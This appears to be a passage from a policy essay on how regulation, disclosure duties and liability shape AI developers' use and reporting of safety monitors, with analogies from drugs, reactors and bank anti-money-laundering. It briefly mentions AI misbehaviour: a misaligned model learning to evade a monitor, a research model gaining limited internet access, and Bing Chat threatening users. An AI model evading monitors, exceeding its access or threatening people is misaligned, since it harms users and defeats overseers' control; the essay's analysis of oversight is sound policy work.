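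The paper gives several reasons developers might be reluctant to share information. One directly concerns review: a company that admits its models work with little human oversight could attract attention from regulators. The paper also mentions worries about rivals and attackers, the risk that a misaligned model could learn to evade a monitor, and the damage that poor test results could do to the company's reputation.

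Charnock and colleagues also report a warning from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely, since they might have to disclose what they found. Drug manufacturers faced a similar temptation to avoid sensors that would reveal more bad tablets. This kind of avoidance would be particularly harmful, and studies of published documents could not detect it, because the company would never have produced the embarrassing result.

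Some developers have instead let outside experts examine their systems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, then used the testers' findings to strengthen the classifiers. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models. These companies clearly let experts see some imperfect safeguards, but inviting experts in is different from facing a regulator who can impose a fine.

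### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

If SB 53's penalties made companies wary of precise promises, their frameworks might have become weaker or vaguer after January 2026.

The best available comparison is from Zhu, who traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, when it applied or how firmly it bound the company. Zhu then checked whether a reader of the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

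For eight of the revisions, the company published an account of what had changed. These accounts did not clearly identify 64% of 392 material changes. They omitted 30% entirely, and for another 34% they named the general subject but not the substance or direction of the change. xAI published no account of its four revisions.

| Revisions | Material changes | Not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|
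| All three completed before SB 53 took effect | 153 | 60% |
| All five completed afterwards | 239 | 67% |
| Anthropic, before | 79 | 56% |
| Anthropic, after | 86 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, before | 32 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, after | 27 | 48% |

The overall rise from 60% to 67% is weak evidence about the law's effect, because the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and they moved in opposite directions. Zhu draws no causal conclusion. SB 53 requires a company to explain why it changed its framework but not to list each change, so a company can probably comply while leaving out many changes.

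Of 306 changes to existing commitments in the frameworks, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That share fell from 78% before SB 53 took effect to 72% afterwards, so companies did not rush to abandon commitments once the law made them enforceable, though they may have abandoned some in advance.

A few changes replaced specific numbers with general language, and look like what a cautious lawyer would recommend. In June 2026, xAI dropped its requirement that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, and adopted a general standard of acceptable risk instead. But Google DeepMind made a similar change before California's SB 53 applied, removing the example of a doubling from its definition of dangerously fast AI research. Developers evidently had reasons to avoid numerical thresholds before the state could fine them for failing to meet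 one.

These percentages are approximate. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and AI models, not other people, did the repeat coding. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on whether the company had announced it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The most prominent promise to disappear was Anthropic's commitment, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training a sufficiently capable model until it had put stronger security in place. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed Anthropic's unilateral commitments to pause. The company now promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

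The timing looks suspicious because SB 53 had begun penalizing developers for breaking published promises only the month before. Anthropic gave a different reason in the announcement that Zhu quotes. It said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that it would continue to describe the risks that the whole industry needed to address together.

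Anthropic had also begun to loosen the promise almost a year before SB 53 became law. Its first framework committed it to pause or delay whenever its ability to build models got ahead of its safety procedures. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The law therefore cannot explain that change, although it may have added to the pressure for the next one.

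Anthropic was open about the main change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to its pause commitment, but much less clear about smaller ones. Its account of the changes was more than 14,000 words long, but Zhu judged that 58 of the 86 material changes could not be clearly identified from it. For example, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without saying so. A company trying to escape notice would more likely have hidden the change to its pause commitment than the change to its audit commitments.

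The episode shows that a developer may withdraw a promise it no longer expects to keep, which is a drawback of making precise promises. It isn't evidence that Anthropic removed a working safeguard from any model.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

A developer's statements can also expose it to legal action under older laws. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs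 and changes to how it designs its models.

An investigation like this could make developers more guarded. Investigators can compare a company's detailed public claims about a monitor with its internal test results, but vague claims give them less to check. Saying nothing in public offers only partial protection, because a subpoena also covers unpublished documents. The greater danger may be that employees stop writing down problems, as the legal guidance quoted by Casper and colleagues encourages them to do.

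Anthropic's remark was a forecast, and there is no sign so far that either company has dropped or hidden a safeguard because of the demands. Both have since published unflattering information. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access. It also described its new controls, including a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In December, Lindsey wrote that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs, but were too unreliable to be a primary line of defence.

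These publications, like the miss rates Google's researchers had published for their probe, are good evidence against the idea that developers reveal only safeguards that work well. Still, each company chose what to publish, and a research post carries less legal risk than a framework the company must follow. A useful test would be to look for monitors that a company describes in its research but leaves out of its frameworks and system cards. If most of these monitors were novel, fear of review would become a much more plausible explanation for the omissions.

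### Other reasons for silence

Several motives could produce the same gap in a filing, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What a company would withhold | What it would still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of review | Novel safeguards, mainly in documents that regulators read | Familiar safeguards, and novel ones in research papers |
| Trade secrets | Methods that a rival could copy | The same methods, in confidence, to regulators and testers |
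| Helping attackers | Thresholds and unfixed weaknesses | The safeguard's existence, and weaknesses it has fixed |
| Competition | Anything that reveals a lead or a coming release | Safety information that reveals little about progress |
| Haste | Whatever staff had no time to write up, good or bad | Material that already exists in a publishable form |

Developers are willing to show government testers their non-public classifiers, which is consistent with both protecting trade secrets and worrying about attackers. Neither motive explains why companies fail to mention changes to their own promises, most of which contain nothing that a rival could copy or an attacker could use.

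There is direct evidence that competition affects what developers promise. Anthropic now makes its willingness to delay depend on whether it has a lead over competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection, and Google DeepMind's lets it consider, when deciding on release, how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors already offer. Developers also restrict scrutiny by competitors. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or ban competitive uses broadly enough to discourage it. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under such terms, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

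It is harder to tell whether competition also discourages developers from disclosing safeguards. In Ding's model, the most advanced laboratories publish the fewest warnings, and they move some of their reports to a confidential channel if they have one. The scorecard does not show this pattern, since OpenAI, one of the most advanced developers, scored highest. But it measured whether outsiders could track versions of a model, and a laboratory can disclose version changes while withholding information about its progress.

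Zhu found that companies failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments clearly, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Haste should affect both equally, so the difference suggests that haste is not the whole explanation. Companies omitted weakened commitments entirely only slightly more often than strengthened ones (33% compared with 30%). Most of the difference therefore came from cases where they mentioned the subject of a commitment but did not make clear how it had changed. Zhu does not infer intent, and suggests that the people who write these accounts may simply be enthusiastic about what they have added.

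Embarrassment alone can discourage developers from disclosing safety problems. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong, and attribute this to public relations. SB 53, which requires developers to report serious incidents, came years later.

None of these studies separated novel safeguards from familiar ones, so the prediction that most clearly distinguishes fear of an unpredictable reviewer from the other explanations remains untested.

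### When a minimum standard lowers safety

A rule can also weaken a company's safety practices when the company knows exactly what the regulator wants. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026, it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying this was "to align with regulatory obligations". Twelve months is the longest interval that the EU code of practice allows between assessments of a framework. This is the clearest case in Zhu's data of a rule influencing a promise, because Microsoft itself linked the change to regulation. But the change affected a timetable rather than a safeguard, and Microsoft was not responding to uncertainty about how a reviewer would react.

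Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a low standard could reduce the safety of a product. Their model has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. Events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces the minimum safety level that one or both companies must reach.
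2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to build in.
4. The specialist decides how much to add, or abandons the product.

In the simplest version, each unit of safety in the finished product earns one unit of revenue, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it contributes. If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each contributes 0.25, because contributing more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety is therefore 0.5.

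Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure that the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.49. The developer can contribute nothing and leave all the work to the specialist, who barely makes a profit but still prefers that to abandoning the product. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the developer is better off.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for finished product | Developer contributes | Specialist contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
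|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.38 does more damage than one of 0.49 because the specialist stops once it meets the minimum. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by contributing its usual 0.25, so the rule has no effect. For this simple version, Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always some minimum below the unregulated level that backfires, as long as both companies get some of the revenue.

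The last row of the table shows that stricter rules for both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. Each company would benefit if the other contributed more. Neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so, but regulation makes that promise binding.

The result depends on assumptions about the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing companies, and finds that minimum standards for either the developer or the companies increase investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and lack of direct competition between specialists. In Tsoy's model, strict standards also reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The analysis covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic replies, and excludes catastrophic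 risks.

The main AI laws described earlier also seem unlikely to backfire. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the safety duties in the EU code apply to developers of the most capable AI models, while the model predicts that a weak rule will backfire when it applies only to companies further down the chain. AI medical devices are closer to that case. The FDA reviews the finished device, so a developer whose general-purpose model is inside it might leave the device maker to add a monitor.

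Even then, the developer would omit the monitor because someone else had to provide one, not because it feared a reviewer's judgment. In both models, companies know the standard in advance and cannot conceal whether they meet it. Neither includes delay, the chance of an unexpected refusal or the option of using a safeguard without claiming it, which are the parts of the decision rule that make filing a novel mechanism risky.

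## Ways to review a safety mechanism without penalising it

Regulators have tried six main ways to keep review from discouraging safety mechanisms. Each reduces a different burden in the decision rule, so it helps only if companies face that burden.

If a regulator reviews a safety mechanism separately from any product, a slow review no longer holds up a whole drug or reactor, so each month of delay (c) costs less. Early meetings let a company learn what evidence the reviewer wants before paying for a study, which lowers the chance of refusal (r). Published evidence standards give every company that information at once, so companies also have less reason to wait and learn from a rival's review.

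With a pre-approved platform, the regulator accepts a basic design once, and each later applicant only has to justify its own additions. With pre-agreed changes, a company can adjust a mechanism within set limits without another review. An assurance against penalty is meant for companies that fear punishment for what a new mechanism does or reveals.

| Industry | Remedy | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
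| Drugs | Separate review of new ingredients | Stalled or cancelled by 2026 | The first drug company still had to go without a precedent |
| Drugs | Early meetings with specialist staff | Companies valued the advice | Front-line assessors did not always follow it |
| High-risk medical devices | Published guidance | Later applicants spent about 40% less time in review | Usually came too late for pioneers |
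| Small aircraft | Published standard, with makers certifying their own compliance | Simpler approval, but no good estimate of accidents prevented | Suits instruments that only give information |
| Reactors | Pre-approved digital platform | Nearly ten years passed before a US plant won approval to use it for reactor protection | The supplier kept changing the platform |
| AI medical devices | Changes agreed in advance | 5.4% of devices had an authorised plan | Covers only changes the company can foresee |
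| Banking | Assurance against penalty | Banks now use AI monitors, but the assurance may not be the reason | Regulators can still punish failures that a trial exposes |

Published guidance has the best evidence behind it, but regulators usually write it after they have reviewed a few examples. Early meetings and separate review can help the first applicant if the staff who give advice can bind the staff who make the decision. The drug industry's experience suggests this is hard to arrange. None of these remedies does much to raise B, the company's own benefit from the mechanism. For example, a generic drug maker that cannot afford a new sensor will still not buy one if the FDA agrees to a meeting.

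### Banks and the monitor that finds old mistakes

American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Banks traditionally looked for these signs with fixed rules, such as flagging a customer who makes several cash deposits just under the $10,000 reporting limit. Machine-learning software can detect more complicated patterns, including networks of accounts that no single rule would connect.

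A better monitor also exposes the failures of the one it replaces. Suppose a bank runs new software on last year's transactions and finds 40 suspicious customers whom its old rules missed. It may have to file 40 late reports, and an examiner could treat them as proof that the bank's controls had been inadequate. Regulators can also order a bank to search several years of old transactions, which is expensive.

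The original decision rule leaves out the cost of failures that a trial might expose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is worth $10 million to the bank, and that there is a 30% chance that a trial will expose failures costing $50 million in fines and remedial work. The expected cost is $15 million, so the bank does not run the trial. If regulators promise leniency and the chance falls to 10%, the expected cost is $5 million and the trial goes ahead. The fear is strongest at banks with the worst controls, where a trial is most likely to find failures and would benefit the public most. But these banks also risk an examiner or a journalist finding the failures first, which gives them a reason to run the trial.

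In December 2018, the Federal Reserve, three other financial regulators and FinCEN encouraged banks to try new methods, including AI, in their *Joint Statement on Innovative Efforts to Combat Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*. They said that a pilot should not by itself draw criticism from supervisors, even if it failed. If an AI system found suspicious activity that a bank's existing process had missed, the regulators would "not automatically assume" that the process was deficient, and would judge it separately from the pilot's results. They also said that using a new method would not lead them to expect more of the bank, and FinCEN offered to consider exemptions from particular rules to make testing easier.

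The regulators said only that a pilot that exposed gaps would "not necessarily" lead to action against the bank, so action remained possible. The statement changed no law, so a bank still had to report suspicious activity that its pilot uncovered. Prosecutors and state regulators had made no promises. The regulators also left each bank to judge when a new system was good enough to replace the old one, so a cautious bank might pay to run both for years.

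Some banks did go ahead with pilots. *Banks face explainability challenges for AML models*, an article in Risk.net, reports that the pilots had early success in spotting suspicious transactions and in finding weaknesses in existing controls. Banks had reason to fear finding those weaknesses. But the article also reports that two years after the Federal Reserve endorsed AI, lenders worried that regulators were about to change their minds.

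The US Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026) describes AI monitoring as current practice at financial institutions, which were using it to detect suspicious activity and reduce false alarms, and were testing generative AI to review cases and draft reports. The Treasury drew partly on more than 220 public comments, many from companies that sell such tools, and gave no adoption figures from before and after 2018. AI also improved greatly in those years, so banks might have adopted it without the statement. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Treasury Outlines Innovation Roadmap for Countering Illicit Finance in Digital Assets* (2026) notes that institutions also described many frustrations in trying to adopt the tools.

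Regulators evidently thought that the 2018 assurance had left work to do, because FinCEN offered another one in April 2026. In a proposed rule, FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), the agency said that banks experimenting responsibly would face no additional risk of major action "solely based on the use of innovative technologies". Like the 2018 statement, this protects the experiment more clearly than it protects the bank from what the experiment finds. Other parts of the proposal would go further:

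- If a bank had designed its anti-money-laundering programme properly, regulators could take major action only over a significant or systemic failure to carry it out.
- Banking regulators would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before most such actions, which could make examiners more consistent.
- Regulators would count the effective use of AI in a bank's favour, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*.

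Counting AI in a bank's favour may matter most, because it raises V, the value of having a reviewer credit the mechanism, while an assurance only reduces a downside. But a bank that found a serious gap would still have to act on it. FinCEN's examples of failures that could justify action against a bank include a monitoring system that misses a material volume of transactions. It says a bank may learn of such a failure from its own tests, so a bank that ignored the warning would be at risk. This limit is sensible because a bank should not be able to discover through a pilot that it is helping criminals and then carry on.

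K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* points out that many of the expectations about innovation appear in the proposal's introduction rather than in the rule's text, so their weight in a dispute is uncertain. Banks also have an older worry, which some have raised with regulators, that examiners might apply 2011 guidance on checking statistical models to anti-money-laundering software. FinCEN agrees that the guidance could be burdensome and a poor fit, but it did not issue the guidance and cannot withdraw it alone. The rule was still only a proposal in September 2026, according to American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), and FinCEN wants to give banks 12 months to prepare once it is final.

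### Repairs that cannot prove fault

American courts have a narrower but firmer protection. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company takes a step that would have made an earlier accident less likely, the injured person cannot use that step to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. If criminals used an AI model to attack a hospital and the developer then added an activation monitor, the hospital could sue, but it could not use the new monitor to prove that the old product was defective.

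The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. A repair is weak evidence of fault, because a careful company may also improve a product after an accident. And if juries could treat repairs as admissions of fault, companies might put off making them. A court can still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a monitor was feasible if the developer denies it.

The protection has gaps that matter for monitors. It covers only steps that a company takes after the harm, and it does not stop a regulator from asking about them. Many federal courts also refuse to extend it to the internal investigation that led to a repair. A court might therefore exclude evidence of the developer's new monitor but admit a report on how many attacks the old safeguards missed. A company's lawyers would then worry more about testing the old safeguards than about the repair, as the banks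 did.

State courts have their own versions of the rule, and some judges doubt that companies need it. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version to strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unrepaired, just to avoid giving evidence to one plaintiff. By the same reasoning, the more banks and AI developers expect to pay for future failures, the less they need a promise of leniency before they will look for them.

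### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

If companies had to disclose every safety mechanism and every test result, they could still limit what they disclose by choosing to learn less, for example by running fewer tests.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed this in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). In their model, a seller can test its product before selling it. If disclosure is voluntary, the unravelling argument applies and buyers are suspicious of silence, so the seller does better to test and publish the results. If the law requires sellers to disclose any results they have, silence means only that the seller has not tested. Buyers no longer assume the worst, so the seller may prefer not to test.

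Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reached a related result in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information companies already have, but companies gather more information when they can keep bad results to themselves. Either effect can be larger, so neither rule is always better for the public.

Suppose a developer can test its monitor for $1 million and thinks good and bad results are equally likely. Publishing a good result would bring in $6 million of business, and publishing a bad one would lose $6 million. Buyers do not expect to see a test, so the developer loses no business if it publishes nothing.

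If disclosure is voluntary, the developer publishes only a good result. The expected gain from testing is half of $6 million, or $3 million, which leaves $2 million after the test's $1 million cost, so the developer runs it. If disclosure is compulsory, the possible gain and loss cancel out, leaving an expected loss of $1 million, so the developer does not test. The public then learns nothing, and the developer never discovers a flaw it might have fixed. METR describes the same incentive in its warning about pressure to publish.

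The usual reply is to require the test as well as the disclosure. The developer in the example would then pay $1 million and publish whatever it found. This works only if the law specifies how demanding the test must be, because otherwise companies will choose easy ones. The duty to test should also apply to the AI model, not the monitor. If only developers with monitors had to run the test, a developer whose monitor was worth $0.5 million to it would remove it to avoid the $1 million cost. Developers would not have this reason to remove a monitor if every covered model had to face a standard set of attacks with whatever safeguards it has.

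Polinsky and Shavell found an exception when companies are strictly liable for all the harm they cause. The two disclosure rules then have the same effect, because a company pays for a dangerous product whether or not buyers knew about the danger. But this requires that victims can trace the harm and that the company can pay, and neither is certain after a large cyber-attack.

### What the remedies would require for AI safeguards

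Separate review would need an evaluator that tests monitors without waiting for a new model. This is technically difficult because a probe reads the activations of one model and may not work on another. An evaluator could instead approve a method of building and testing probes, then run a shorter check on each model that uses it. An approved method would be the closest AI equivalent of a pre-approved reactor platform, and it would have the same weakness if developers kept changing it.

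*Certified Safe* proposes a timetable for early meetings, based on how the FAA certifies aircraft. The regulator would first authorise a developer to train a model. During training, the regulator would draw up the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A developer could learn what its monitor had to achieve while there was still time to improve it. The proposal would work better for a monitor that engineers had already designed than for one they invented a month before release.

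The same proposal names two difficulties that any published standard would face: writing requirements that are specific and cover all the important dangers, and creating experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. For a monitor, a standard would have to specify the kinds of attack, the acceptable miss rate for each and the number of false alarms that customers should tolerate.

A safety case, like those nuclear companies write, would leave more of these choices to the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers write one for each system. Reviewers would assume that the system was unsafe until the safety case convinced them otherwise. The format suits novel mechanisms because the developer can explain what its monitor contributes, and how the system would remain safe if the monitor missed an attack, instead of having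 to match the monitor to an item on a checklist.

Buhl and colleagues also show how a safety case could allow for later changes. Their sketch includes a margin for a year of improvements in how people use the model and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model goes beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case. A developer could define a similar margin for a monitor, for instance by letting engineers retrain it as long as it catches at least as many attacks as before on a test they have not used in training. This would work much like the change plans for AI medical devices.

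This flexibility does not make review predictable, because reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that methods for writing AI safety cases are immature and that regulators need more capacity to review them. Publishing past decisions and the reasons for them would help, although developers would want to remove details that attackers could use.

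Incident reporting offers the closest match to the banks' assurance. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose protecting AI companies from punitive enforcement if they report incidents promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. Developers would have to report severe events on a short list and could report others voluntarily, because a broad or vague duty may discourage participation or overwhelm the regulator with poor reports.

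Gailmard and colleagues surveyed 11 existing reporting systems and found that four clearly protect at least some reporters from liability, while three offer no formal protection. NASA's aviation safety reporting system is among the most generous, since it protects reporters from some FAA penalties, including the suspension of a pilot's certificate. Gailmard and colleagues credit its anonymous reports with improving safety culture. But a pilot who admits a mistake is in a different position from a company that profits from the product it is reporting on, so the same protection may be too generous for an AI developer.

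A reporting system for AI would also have to avoid punishing developers for having good monitors. Suppose two developers each face 100 serious attacks. The one with a strong monitor detects and reports 90, and the other detects and reports 20. A reader who saw only the totals would think the first developer had the bigger problem. Gailmard and colleagues warn that incident counts mean little without figures on how much people use a system. Developers should therefore also report how much traffic they monitor and how they discovered each incident, and regulators should count it in a developer's favour when its own monitor detected the incident.

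### What the remedies could cost

A promise of leniency can protect careless developers. Under the safe harbour that Gailmard and colleagues propose, a developer that failed to check an obvious weakness might escape punishment if its failure was not wilful. A narrower promise would do less damage. Regulators could agree not to use a company's voluntary test as evidence against it, but still punish any failure they could prove in another way. They could also end the protection if the company did not fix the problem within, say, 90 days. Victims should keep their right to compensation, since the protection is meant to encourage companies to look for problems, not to reduce what they pay for causing them.

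Approval creates a different danger, because an approved safeguard may later fail. Like device makers that could once rely on FDA clearance in court, an AI developer with an approved monitor might have less reason to look for attacks that get past it. Buhl and colleagues note that critics say safety cases can also give false assurance. They add that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little evidence on how well they work. If many developers adopted the same approved monitor, one new attack technique could defeat it everywhere at once, like a common-cause failure in a reactor. Approval should therefore expire unless the developer shows that the monitor still works, and it should not protect the developer from lawsuits.

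Standards are hardest to write while methods are changing quickly. A standard written a few years ago might well have required monitors that read only a model's written reasoning, and those monitors are now less dependable. A standard based on results, such as the share of attacks a monitor catches, would let developers change methods, but the test attacks would still go out of date. Gailmard and colleagues suggest regular reviews and expiry dates for reporting rules, and regulators could apply both to safeguard standards.

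Frequent revisions to a standard bring back some of the uncertainty it is meant to remove. A developer that spends six months gathering evidence needs to know that the regulator will still accept it. Regulators could publish new tests as soon as the tests are ready but continue to accept evidence from the old ones for a fixed period, with an exception for newly discovered dangers. A year might be reasonable for ordinary improvements, but even a month could be too long for an attack that criminals are already using.
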